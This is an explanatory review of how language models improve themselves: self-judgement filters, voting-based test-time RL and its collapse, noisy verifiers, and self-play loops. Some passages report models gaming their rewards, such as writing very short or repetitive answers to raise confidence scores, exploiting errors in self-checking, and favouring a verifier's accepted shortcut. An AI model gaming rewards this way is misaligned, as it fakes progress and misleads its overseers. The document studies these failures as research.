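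A judge can therefore be very strict and still be useful. If it accepts only 10% of correct answers but just 2% of wrong ones, the share of correct answers rises from 20% to 56%, although the model has to write many more answers to get enough training data. A judge's overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether its filter helps. In this example, a judge that accepts a random tenth of all answers is right 74% of the time, because most answers are wrong, but it leaves the share of correct answers unchanged. The judge that accepts 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones raises that share, even though it is right only 64% of the time.

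The condition has to hold within each problem. For example, a model might get 90% of its answers right on the easy half of a problem set and 10% right on the hard half. If it accepts 90% of its answers to easy problems and 10% of its answers to hard ones, regardless of whether they are correct, 82% of the accepted answers are correct, compared with 50% of all answers. But for any given problem, the accepted answers are no more likely to be correct than the rest, because the model has only separated easy problems from hard ones.

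RL that uses the judgements as rewards has the same threshold. With large groups, the average reward on a problem is $pt+(1-p)f$, so a correct attempt has an expected advantage of $(1-p)(t-f)$ and a wrong one has $-p(t-f)$. If $f$ is greater than $t$, both signs flip and training reinforces the errors.

### Early attempts at self-correction

*Constitutional AI*, a 2022 paper by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, described a training method that relied heavily on self-critique. A model criticised and rewrote its own responses using a short list of written principles, and the researchers trained it on the rewrites. In a second stage, they used a model's judgements about which of two responses was better as the reward for RL.

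A year later, in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues tested how such abilities depend on model size by asking models to avoid stereotypes and discrimination. The request began to have an effect at about 22 billion parameters, and it generally worked better in larger models and in those with more training from human feedback.

Self-critique proved harder for reasoning. In 2023, Huang, Chen and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that models reviewing their own solutions without outside feedback often failed to improve them and sometimes made them worse. Some earlier successes had depended on using the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. One likely reason is that a wrong step in a calculation can look just like a right one, which makes it harder to spot than a stereotype,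 which is often visible in the wording of a response.

Revision helps only if the model repairs more answers than it spoils. If it repairs a share $r$ of its wrong answers and spoils a share $d$ of its correct ones, its accuracy $p$ rises only while $p$ is below $r/(r+d)$. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) counted both kinds of change when Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with 4 billion parameters, revised its solutions to 100 logic puzzles. One revision repaired 27 of 41 wrong answers and spoiled 12 of 59 correct ones, raising the number of correct answers from 59 to 74. At these rates, a model would break even at an accuracy of about 76%, and one that started at 95% would fall to about 79%. A strong model can therefore lose accuracy by revising its answers to easy problems, even if it is good at repairing its mistakes.

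### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much models could gain from judging their own answers. They define the *generation-verification gap* as the average quality of a model's answers after reweighting them by a verifier's scores, minus the average quality before. In self-improvement, the model is its own verifier. For a single problem and a judge that either accepts or rejects, the gap is $p'-p$, or

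$$\text{gap}=\frac{p(1-p)(t-f)}{pt+(1-p)f}$$

The gap is about 13 percentage points in the first example above and −6 in the second. Since the reweighting happens within each problem, recognising which problems are easy does not increase the gap. The *relative gap* is the gap divided by its largest possible value, $1-p$. A gap of about 13 points out of a possible 80 is a relative gap of 17%.

The researchers tested models without instruction training from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model wrote 128 responses per problem and judged each response once. In one method, the score was the probability the model gave to the word "Correct" rather than "Incorrect". In another, the model wrote out its reasons before giving a verdict or a score from 1 to 10. In a third, it compared answers in pairs, as in a knockout tournament.

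The smallest Qwen-1.5 model solved 11% of the GSM8K problems, but its gap was never above half a point and was often negative. Song and colleagues conclude that small models, including this one, Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B, cannot improve themselves. Their detailed results only partly support this. The latter two models had gaps below one point when they wrote out their reasons, but gaps between 2 and 5 points when the filter kept only the answers with the highest probability of "Correct". This second method failed in some larger models. It raised Qwen-1.5 7B's accuracy by about 7 points but lowered that of the 14-billion-parameter version by 2 to 6. The threshold therefore depends on how the model is asked for its judgement as well as on its size.

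When the models gave scores with reasons, the relative gap tended to rise with the logarithm of pre-training compute. In the Qwen-1.5 family it rose from about zero at 0.5 billion parameters to 15% at 72 billion, although it was slightly lower at 7 billion than at 4 billion. The absolute gap showed no such trend, partly because stronger models have fewer errors left to remove. The relative gap also showed no clear trend in two of the three instruction-trained families tested. A later section discusses how these exceptions affect extrapolating the gap to future models.

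Song and colleagues also had models judge each other's answers. The gap was wider when the judge was more capable and narrower when the model writing the answers was more capable, because a better model's mistakes are harder to detect. A model that improves at solving problems therefore needs to improve at judging too, or the gap will close.

### Easy to check in theory

A solution that is easy to check in theory may still be hard for a model to check. Song and colleagues gave models 288 four-by-four sudoku puzzles. Checking a solution only requires looking for repeated numbers, but only the largest models clearly improved when their answers were filtered by their own judgement. Filtering raised Qwen-2 72B's accuracy from 9% to 26%, while the 7-billion-parameter version did not improve. The researchers suggest that pre-training data contains many checked mathematics solutions but few checked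 sudokus.

Trivia questions gave almost no gap at any model size, even for a model that answered 41% of them correctly. Song and colleagues argue that recognising a fact takes the same knowledge as recalling it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) complicate this explanation in *The Future of Facts*. They trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and tested them throughout training. The models consistently learned to recognise a fact before they could recall it. Similarly, commercial models, including GPT 5.4, could verify some older or less widely covered real events that they could not recall.

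The results are compatible because the tests differ. Davidson and colleagues mostly gave the model a correct answer and a false one to judge, while self-improvement requires the model to produce the correct answer itself at least occasionally. A model that can recognise a fact but never recalls it has passed the judgement threshold but still faces a rarity threshold, because its own answers contain nothing correct to select.

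Davidson and colleagues also found that training a model on new information can damage its judgement. After training on a changed version of a fact, models gave the new answer to open questions but often accepted both the old and new answers as correct. Accepting outdated answers raises $f$ in the filtering formula.

### Why repeated filtering stops working

If each judgement were an independent guess with fixed acceptance rates, repeated filtering would be very effective. In the first example, the ratio of correct to wrong answers would double every round, raising accuracy from 20% to 80% in four rounds.

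Most of the benefit comes in the first few rounds. Song and colleagues repeatedly filtered and retrained Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on GSM8K, and the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds at every size. A model that accepts a wrong argument once will usually accept it again, so after the first round removes the mistakes it can recognise, the errors that remain are mostly ones it accepts.

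Measured improvement can also overstate the effect of a model's judgement. In the two smaller models, accuracy rose more after the first round than it would have from filtering alone, because training also taught them the required answer format.

Accuracy on the first attempt rose over these rounds, but the share of problems solved at least once in many attempts fell. That share did not fall when the researchers filtered with the true answers, but it did when the 72-billion-parameter model judged the 7-billion-parameter one, so a more capable judge did not solve the problem. If a judge accepts a common wrong answer, repeated training makes that answer more common and rare correct answers less likely.

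### Knights and knaves at three sizes

The study by Qi and colleagues is the clearest comparison of self-judgement with true labels. Its puzzles describe people who either always tell the truth (knights) or always lie (knaves), and the solver must work out which is which. Each puzzle has exactly one solution, and puzzles with more people are harder. The models were trained on puzzles with two or three people and tested on puzzles with two to eight.

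For each puzzle, a model wrote eight solutions and judged each one 16 times. A solution counted as correct if the share of judgements in its favour reached a chosen cut-off, such as 60%, and as wrong if the share against it did. The researchers discarded the rest, then trained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred response in each pair more likely relative to the other. In the version with revision, the model criticised and rewrote its solutions, and each pair consisted of a solution judged wrong and a rewrite judged correct. The table gives average test accuracy. The figures for training on the model's own judgements use the best of four cut-offs.

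| Training | 1 billion parameters | 4 billion | 12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 31.0% | 47.5% |
| Own judgements | 8.4% | 40.7% | 51.1% |
| Own judgements, with revision | 7.8% | 42.2% | 52.8% |
| True labels | 12.5% | 46.6% | 53.6% |

The smallest model barely gained from its own judgements even with the best cut-off, and its accuracy fell with the other three. It did learn from true labels, so it was finding enough correct solutions but was held back by poor judgement.

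The 4-billion-parameter model improved a great deal when trained in stages, first on puzzles with two or three people and then on puzzles with four or five, which brought its accuracy to 44.8%. It remained weak on the hardest puzzles, with six to eight people, where its accuracy rose from 10% to about 21% with its own judgements and to about 30% when the last stage used true labels. After three rounds of training on its own judgements, it solved 44.1% of the test puzzles on the first attempt, up from 31.0%. The share it solved at least once in 32 attempts stayed at about 78%, so self-judgement made the model more reliable without noticeably increasing the range of puzzles it could solve.

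At 12 billion parameters, revision brought the model within a point of a comparison model trained with true labels. True labels may still have had more to offer, because the comparison model did not revise its solutions and had only one round of training. For the 4-billion-parameter model, a second stage with true labels added almost 7 points.

The researchers also counted the models' mistakes in judging 50 correct and 50 wrong solutions. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model accepted 52% of the correct solutions and 42% of the wrong ones. The smallest model accepted 32% and 30%. DPO depends on how often the model ranks a correct solution above a wrong one. If a model accepts a fraction $t$ of correct solutions and $f$ of wrong ones, the ratio of right to wrong orderings is $t(1-f)$ to $f(1-t)$, or about 1.5 to 1 for the larger model and 1.1 to 1 for the smaller. These ratios fit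 the training results, but the samples are so small that chance could explain even the larger model's advantage.

Qi and colleagues identify the low acceptance of correct solutions as an important bottleneck. Under the filtering formula, low acceptance alone would only reduce the amount of training data. The smallest model's more basic problem is that it accepted wrong solutions almost as often as correct ones.

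### Where the threshold lies

Qi and colleagues suggest that self-improvement on these puzzles needs a base accuracy of about 30%. Three model sizes are too few to locate a threshold that precisely, and the study included no Gemma model with a base accuracy between 7.8% and 31.0%. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters started at 17.3% and gained 2 points from training on its own judgements, compared with 13 from training on true labels. This looks more like a benefit that grows gradually with base accuracy than one that requires a sharp minimum.

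The paper also cites studies of R-Zero, EMPO and Intuitor in which models with only 1.5 or 3 billion parameters improved themselves. R-Zero and EMPO reward agreement between a model's answers, and Intuitor rewards confidence, so none of these methods requires the model to read a solution and find its mistakes. A small model may therefore be below the threshold for one kind of self-judgement and above it for another.

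The task and the prompt matter as well. On a sample of 60 questions, Gemma 3 4B's judgements were right 81–89% of the time for competition mathematics but only 53–60% for knights-and-knaves puzzles. Changing the prompt raised the 27B version's accuracy on the puzzles from 68% to 90%. A developer who tried only the worst prompt could easily conclude that the model was not ready to learn from its own judgements.

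Self-judgement helped less on broader material. After training on questions that included proofs and scientific problems, Gemma 3 4B gained 1.6 points on a set of competition problems and 2.9 on word problems with tables. Using 40,000 training pairs instead of 20,000 reduced its accuracy on two of the five benchmarks. Qi and colleagues suspect the model could not reliably tell sound reasoning from plausible mistakes, but they could not separate this from the effect of changing the questions.

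### Learning from agreement

A model can also judge its answers by how often they agree. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), introduced in 2025, uses this agreement to train models on problems without known answers. It samples many attempts at each problem, treats the most common answer as correct and rewards every attempt that gives it.

This method accepts only the attempts that match the most common answer. If that answer is correct, the method judges every attempt correctly, but if it is wrong, the method rejects every correct attempt. The correct answer does not need a majority of the votes, only more than any other answer. If 30% of attempts are correct and the other 70% are divided equally among five wrong answers, each wrong answer gets 14% and the correct one wins. If 40% of attempts instead make the same mistake, that mistake wins, and collecting more votes only makes this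 more certain. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the correct answer is often not the most common one on complex tasks, for instance because the model has a systematic bias.

Training then strengthens whichever answer started ahead. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, proved that the probability of the initial favourite approaches 1, provided that it stays the favourite and each update makes it more likely. If $q$ is its current probability and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the current model, then training fully on one round of votes would give it a probability of

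$$q'=\frac{q\,e^{1/\beta}}{q\,e^{1/\beta}+1-q}$$

The formula applies in the same way whether the model's favoured answer is correct or wrong. He and colleagues saw the same tendency when they trained a small model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a related reward for confidence. In 22 cases, training only made the model more certain of its original answer. In the other three, two answers changed from wrong to correct and one changed from correct to wrong.

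*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes from this kind of evidence that the headline gains from TTRL are largely "an illusion of learning", limited by how often the model's most common answer was correct before training. This is too dismissive if the goal is a more reliable model, since raising accuracy on a problem from 40% to 90% is useful. But it is a fair objection to the claim that voting teaches a model to solve problems on which its most common answer is wrong.

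Training a model on its votes on one problem can still affect its answers to others. He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which the model's most common answer was almost always wrong and trained the model on its own votes. It became more confident in its mistakes on these problems, but its scores on two mathematics competitions improved. They think the training made the model favour its most likely answers on other problems too, which helps wherever those answers are correct. The filtering formula predicts the effect only on the problems being judged.

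### When early gains turn into collapse

The gains usually do not last when the training set is large. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, rewarding answers that matched either the majority vote or the true answer. At first, the two methods produced similar improvements on competition problems. Later, the reward for matching the majority kept rising while accuracy fell. Changing the training settings delayed the collapse, but even with the most stable combination, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

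Rewards based on confidence failed in other ways, because the model learned to raise its confidence without improving its answers. When the reward was the probability of the whole response, the model learned to write very short answers, because every additional token lowers that probability. When the model was rewarded for low entropy, it learned to repeat itself, since repeated text is easy to predict.

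The starting model affects how soon the collapse comes. In the same study, reward accuracy fell almost to zero by step 40 for Llama-3.1-8B and by step 200 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. It stayed above 80% throughout the run for a version of the Qwen model already fine-tuned on worked reasoning.

Wrong votes are an important cause. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) used true answers to reduce the influence of wrongly labelled problems almost to zero while keeping the correctly labelled ones. In most models, this worked about as well as training on true answers throughout. The method needs the answers that voting was meant to replace, but its results show that correct votes are useful and wrong ones do much of the damage. Other researchers are trying to make the votes more reliable, and a method in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) matched or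 beat the strongest version of TTRL in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark.

With the number of training steps held constant, He and colleagues found that runs on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while runs on 512 or more collapsed. Wrong votes on individual problems do not explain why the size of the training set matters so much. In extreme cases, models trained on their own votes give the same answer to every problem, which earns the maximum reward because all their votes agree.

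Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains this with a model in which every problem has two possible answers, A and B. The preference for A on problem $i$ is

$$z_i=u_i+\lambda v$$

Here $u_i$ belongs to that problem alone, $v$ is shared by all problems, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the shared influence. In a language model, $v$ could be a general preference for short answers or for a particular number. If the model gives A with probability $p$ and votes with three samples, training pushes $z_i$ by an average amount proportional to

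$$F=p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

This favours A when $p$ is above one half and B when it is below. If half of the problems lean each way, their pushes on the shared parameter cancel out. But if chance moves the shared parameter slightly towards A while the model is undecided, with $p$ between about 0.21 and 0.79, the pushes towards A strengthen and those towards B weaken, so the shared preference grows. Outside that range, where the model is more confident, small shared shifts shrink until they disappear.

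Which outcome wins depends on the number of problems. With $N$ problems, each gets only $1/N$ of the training and takes $N$ times as long to become confident. The shared parameter learns from all of them, so its growth does not slow down. In Ding's simulations, collapse began when the number of problems exceeded about

$$N_c\approx\frac{2.6}{\lambda^2\ln(F_{\max}/F_0)}$$

where $F_0$ is the size of the push at the start and $F_{\max}$ is its largest possible value, about 0.096. If $\lambda$ is 0.1 and the model initially gives its preferred answers 62% of the time, the limit is about 500 problems. If it gives them 73% of the time, the limit is about 4,500. A moderately more decisive base model can thus tolerate a much larger training set, even if its favourite answers are no more accurate.

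Ding tested the explanation by training a small transformer on its own votes. Removing the shared direction prevented the collapse entirely, and restoring it brought the collapse back. The theory was much less successful at using measurements from the start of training to predict which runs would collapse, partly because training changes how strongly problems influence each other. A bonus for using a variety of answers stopped the model from giving the same answer everywhere, but another shared error then grew and accuracy still fell. A model that judges its own answers well enough at the start may therefore not continue to do so, because training also changes its judgement.

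Training can be more stable when a model judges the content of an answer than when it counts votes. In a study by He and colleagues, two small models checked their own solutions to Countdown number puzzles. Reward accuracy fell at around step 200, as the models began to exploit mistakes in the checking, then recovered while the models kept improving. An instruction-trained model succeeded with both checking prompts, while the base model succeeded with only one. Checking the arithmetic in these puzzles is simple, so the result may not extend to tasks where answers are much harder to judge.

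### How many wrong verdicts RL can tolerate

Even external verifiers make mistakes. Unit tests miss bugs, and answer checkers reject correct answers in an unexpected format. *Rate or Fate?* analyses RL with such a verifier and finds the same boundary as for filtering. Training improves the model if the verifier accepts correct answers at a higher rate than wrong ones, and makes it worse if that rate is lower. In the paper's theory, a smaller difference $t-f$ between these rates slows learning but does not change the final result.

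The researchers tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly reversing some of the verifier's verdicts. The model solved 12.8% of the validation problems before training. The table shows its accuracy after 1,410 updates, averaged over five runs.

| Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Difference | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
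| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

Training switches from helping the model to harming it close to where the theory predicts. Even a verifier that accepted 70% of wrong programs helped somewhat, while one slightly worse than chance almost eliminated the model's ability. The collapse may have been so severe because responses grew longer and ran over the length limit, which made the verifier reject more correct programs. The experiment cannot confirm that noisy and perfect verifiers lead to the same final accuracy, since the runs ended before accuracy levelled off.

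Random errors are also easier to tolerate than systematic ones. Suppose a verifier accepts 80% of correct programs and 40% of wrong ones on average, but always accepts one particular wrong shortcut. The shortcut then earns more reward on average than a correct program, but the large difference of 0.4 between the average rates doesn't show this. If the model finds the shortcut often enough, training can favour it, which creates a competition threshold.

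Evidence from real test suites is more reassuring. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied RL with tests that accepted some wrong programs, using models from three families. Training did not make these undetected errors more common in any family, and in one they became rarer. The paper still warns against judging a test suite by its average error rate, because the errors it misses are concentrated in particular tasks. The tasks with the weakest tests were largely the same across families, with correlations of 0.69 to 0.75. Models from different families tend to make similar mistakes, so switching models would not remove most of the risk from weak tests.

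## Self-play and self-made problems

The methods described so far need someone to supply the problems, even when the model judges its own answers. Self-play removes this requirement by having the model compete against a copy of itself or write problems for itself to solve.

### Why some games need no starting skill

In Go, every finished game has a winner, even if both players choose their moves at random. A player that faces a copy of itself wins about half of its games, however weak or strong it is. Success is therefore never rare, and the opponent improves as fast as the player does.

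*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that started from random play and learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) entirely from games against itself. The earlier program AlphaGo had first learned from databases of human games. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), AlphaZero was slightly stronger than even AlphaGo Zero, which also learned by self-play but played only Go. Human games were therefore helpful but not necessary for learning Go.

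AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 program for the strategy game StarCraft II, learned to imitate human players before it competed against copies of itself. To win a match, a player has to gather resources, build an army and attack, which can take thousands of actions. Random players would hardly ever get that far, so their wins would provide little information about good strategy. Self-play can start from random play only if winning is evidence of skill even among beginners.

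Language models can learn from simple games in the same way. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu et al., 2025) used tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a three-card game) and a negotiation game. One model plays both sides, writing out its reasoning before each move. The rules determine the result, and RL then updates the model on both players' moves. Before training, the base model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in 17.5% of tic-tac-toe games and 21.5% of poker games, which was worse than choosing moves at random. After 400 steps of self-play on all three games, it won about 54% of games in each of the two.

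The researchers also trained models against fixed opponents. Training against random opponents collapsed. After 16 steps, a model training against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite won none of its games, while the self-play model won 52% against its own version from 16 steps earlier. The model facing Gemini eventually won 62.5% of its games, so it could still learn despite its early losses. But it improved less than the self-play model on reasoning benchmarks, which Liu and colleagues attribute to learning one opponent's weaknesses.

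Self-play needed one adjustment to remain stable. In tic-tac-toe, for example, the first player has an advantage, so a win by that player is weaker evidence of good play. The researchers therefore compared each reward with the average for the same game and role. Without this correction, the model almost stopped writing out its reasoning, and its benchmark scores fell.

### What a self-made problem has to provide

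Most tasks have no opponent, so a language model has to create the challenge itself. In a *proposer-solver loop*, the model writes problems in one role and attempts them in the other. The problems must make sense and be neither trivial nor hopeless for the current solver, and something has to check the answers. In a board game, the rules and the opponent meet these requirements. In other tasks, developers do much of this work by hand, and *LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) notes how much human effort goes into continually making problems of suitable difficulty.

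The best difficulty follows from the advantages used in RL. Suppose that the solver succeeds with probability $p$. In a large group of attempts, a success has an advantage of $1-p$ and a failure has an advantage of $-p$. The average squared advantage, a simple measure of the strength of the signal, is

$$p(1-p)^2+(1-p)p^2=p(1-p)$$

This is highest at a success rate of 50%, where it equals 0.25. It falls to 0.09 at 10% or 90%, and to about 0.01 at 1% or 99%.

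Some proposers target a solver success rate other than 50%. In *Absolute Zero*, discussed below, the proposer's reward is one minus the solver's measured success rate, or zero if every attempt fails. With $n$ attempts, the expected reward is $(1-p)-(1-p)^n$, so if the solver makes eight attempts, the proposer earns the most from problems that the solver gets right about 26% of the time. *OpenSIR* (2025) targets about 70%. The signal at these two rates is 77% and 84% of its maximum, so avoiding the extremes matters more than the exact target.

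As with the parity problems described earlier, a solver may learn nothing useful from a strong signal. If a proposer asks whether a hidden coin landed heads or tails, the solver will be right half the time no matter how long it trains.

### Problems that a computer can check

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) builds its self-play loop around Python. The model writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. The system rejects programs that crash, use certain unsafe packages or give different outputs when run twice. It then hides one part of each valid example, and the same model has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several input-output pairs. Python checks the answers, and RL trains the model on both proposing and solving before it proposes new problems.

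The researchers supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and they say the model could have started without it. The version built on Qwen2.5-7B-Coder averaged 50.4% on coding and mathematics benchmarks, 1.8 points above the best earlier model of its kind, although the earlier models had trained on human-selected problems.

Training the proposer contributed little of this improvement. With the ordinary 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the full method raised the average score from 39.8% to 46.8%. Rewarding only the solver and prompting the current model for new problems still raised it to 45.4%. The base model could already write useful programs, and Python supplied the correct answers.

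Self-play for software engineering uses larger and more realistic tasks. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) trains one model to plant bugs in real code and then repair them. The model started as a version of CWM, Meta's 32-billion-parameter coding model, that had been fine-tuned but not yet trained with RL. When simply asked for bugs, it soon made only superficial one-line changes, which taught it little. Better instructions helped, and continued self-play worked better than training only to repair bugs saved from earlier rounds.

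Fresh problems probably help because the solver keeps changing. *OpenSIR* reports that when its problem-writer stayed fixed, the solver's success rate drifted from about 72% to 65%, away from the target, and performance fell. In the *Absolute Zero* comparison, the proposer received no rewards of its own, but it was still the current model, so its problems could change as the solver improved.

*SWE-growth* (2026) adds a frozen teacher to the software loop, in which an injector writes bugs and a student tries to repair them. The teacher attempts the same repairs with an equal budget. If the student always fails but the teacher succeeds, the bug is hard but not impossible. The student's success rate alone cannot distinguish these two cases. The injector also needs training before self-play begins, using examples built from real, resolved software issues. Only bugs that pass checks on running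 code enter the training set.

### When the model has to supply the answers

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, tried to do without an external checker. They made two copies of a base model, a Challenger and a Solver, and repeated the following steps:

1. The Challenger writes mathematics questions, and the Solver answers each one ten times. The Challenger's reward is highest when half of the answers agree with the most common one, with a penalty for repetitive questions.
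2. After five training steps, the Challenger writes 8,000 new questions. The researchers keep those on which between three and seven of the Solver's ten answers agree.
3. The Solver trains for 15 steps, using its own most common answer as the correct one.

The Challenger therefore aims for 50% agreement, which may be very different from 50% accuracy. As the questions became harder, the majority answer became less reliable. In one sample, the share of majority answers that matched GPT-4o's fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third.

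All the models eventually got worse. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after one round, while the 4-billion-parameter model improved for three rounds and dropped sharply in the fourth. Wrong labels do not fully explain the difference. In a separate check using Gemini, 71% of the labels were correct at the smallest model's peak but only 49% at the larger model's, so the larger model apparently kept improving despite more errors. Huang and colleagues suspect that training on self-made data also reduces variety and amplifies a model's biases.

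Some independent evidence points to a loss of variety. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) studied R-Zero with 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter models and found that the problems stopped becoming meaningfully more diverse early on, around the time the solver levelled off. Measures based on wording did not detect this plateau. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) describes a broader pattern in which proposer-solver loops improve quickly, then collapse within a few rounds as the problems drift towards trivial or unsolvable ones.

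Controlling which problems enter training may matter more than the reward. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) found that a strict filter on the proposer's tasks kept training stable with every reward tested, even one based only on whether the solver's answers agreed with each other. Without the filter, none of these rewards kept training stable. Giving the proposer access to true answers made matters worse if the solver was still rewarded for agreeing with itself. The proposer then concentrated on clean tasks, where the solver could most quickly learn to agree with itself without being right.

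### How gains vary with the base model

The table shows average benchmark scores before and after self-play. Each method used different benchmarks, so the scores are comparable only within a method.

| Method | Base model | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Absolute Zero* | Qwen2.5-3B-Coder | 35.0 | 40.7 | 5.7 |
| *Absolute Zero* | Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 40.2 | 50.4 | 10.2 |
| *Absolute Zero* | Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 40.1 | 53.3 | 13.2 |
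| *Absolute Zero* | Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 | 19.2 | 3.2 |
| *R-Zero* | Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.6 | 49.9 | 7.4 |
| *R-Zero* | Qwen3-8B-Base | 48.6 | 53.7 | 5.1 |
| *R-Zero* | OctoThinker-3B | 26.6 | 29.3 | 2.7 |
| *R-Zero* | OctoThinker-8B | 36.4 | 38.5 | 2.1 |
| *SPIRAL* | Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 44.5 | 10.5 |
| *SPIRAL* | Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 49.6 | 10.1 |
| *SPIRAL* | OctoThinker-8B | 25.8 | 33.8 | 8.0 |
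| *SPIRAL* | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.9 | 2.0 |

In *Absolute Zero*, larger models gained more from training. The 3-billion-parameter model levelled off on problems like those it trained on, while the two larger Qwen models were still improving after 200 steps. The 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter models started with almost the same average score but gained different amounts, so the starting score alone did not predict how much they would learn.

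The other two methods show no such increase. In both, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model gained at least as much as the 8-billion one. The type of base model seems to matter more. In *SPIRAL*, OctoThinker-8B, a Llama model trained further on data meant to prepare it for RL, gained four times as much as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from a similar starting score. A high starting score can also limit the gain. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already learned reasoning from DeepSeek's R1 started at 60.4 and gained only 1.4 points.

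Llama's small gain in *Absolute Zero* is not good evidence of a threshold specific to self-play. Zhao and colleagues compared the self-play model with a version of the same Llama model trained by RL on human-selected problems, which improved by 4.5 points. That is only a little more than Llama gained from its own problems, so the small gain probably reflects mostly a difficulty with RL in general.

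Two other projects support an advantage for larger models. *Tool-R0* (2026), which trains models to use software tools, reports that weaker models often stopped improving within a few rounds, while stronger ones improved more slowly but for longer. In *SPARQ* (2025), models with 2 and 9 billion parameters trained on their own problems and improved by 15% and 20%, respectively, relative to their starting points. The 9-billion-parameter model also learned more from problems written by larger models than from those written by a 2-billion-parameter model. Better models therefore seem both to write better exercises and to learn more from them.

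### Stepping stones toward unsolved problems

A model that cannot solve a problem may still be able to write easier exercises that would help it learn to. Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, using a method called SOAR. They selected competition problems that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts, and used half for training and half for testing.

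One copy of the model, the teacher, writes sets of 64 questions with answers. A second copy, the student, trains on each set for ten RL steps and is then tested on 64 hard problems from the training half. The teacher's reward is the student's improvement on this test. The student normally returns to its earlier state after each test, but if average improvement over recent rounds exceeds one percentage point, the best student becomes the new starting point instead. The teacher gets no information about the hard problems except the test results.

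RL on the hard MATH problems alone gave a pass@32 of 9.6% on the test half. Adding the teacher's best questions raised this to about 19%. Making four times as many attempts at the hard problems, without the questions, added only 2.8 points. The self-written questions provided three-quarters of the benefit of the 6,750 problems in the official MATH training set. They also helped on Olympiad problems that the teacher had not trained for.

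The teacher did not become better at solving the hard problems, so writing useful exercises and solving hard problems are partly separate abilities. Questions from an untrained teacher sometimes worked just as well, but they were less reliable. The knowledge was already in the model, and RL made the teacher use it more consistently.

According to Claude Sonnet 4.5, 63% of the useful questions were well posed, but only 32.8% had fully correct answers. A second kind of teacher, rewarded for moderately difficult questions instead of exam results, wrote correct answers more often (55%) but covered a much narrower range of ideas. Students learned less from its questions, and one of the three teachers trained this way produced little or no progress on any benchmark. SOAR could tolerate many wrong exercises because the exam used real answers and teachers received less reward for question sets that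 did harm, so these results do not show that correctness is unimportant.

The base model could in fact solve some of these problems when the researchers drew new samples. The exam needs such occasional successes, because if the student fails every question before and after training, all question sets earn the same reward and the teacher learns nothing. *GASP* (2026), which presents a related method for programming, makes this criticism of SOAR and also points to the computation needed to train students repeatedly. Its method leads the solver towards hard problems through intermediate ones, without making the teacher's reward depend on progress on the hard problems.

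AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematical proofs, uses related problems in a more focused way. It writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that when AlphaProof cannot prove a difficult statement within its search budget, it trains at test time on variants of that statement together with the original. This follows general training on about 80 million problems. AlphaProof may be able to prove some of the variants and learn techniques that the original needs. Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and a geometry system had solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof solved three of these, including the hardest.

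In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a similar idea in a long training run. They started with 3,323 target theorems and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, which already had extensive RL training in Lean. In each round, a Conjecturer writes a simpler, related theorem for every target that is still unsolved. The Solver makes eight attempts at each target and each new theorem, and Lean checks the proofs. The Conjecturer earns more reward for theorems that the Solver proves only occasionally. A third copy of the model, the Guide, also scores each new theorem for clarity and relevance to its target.

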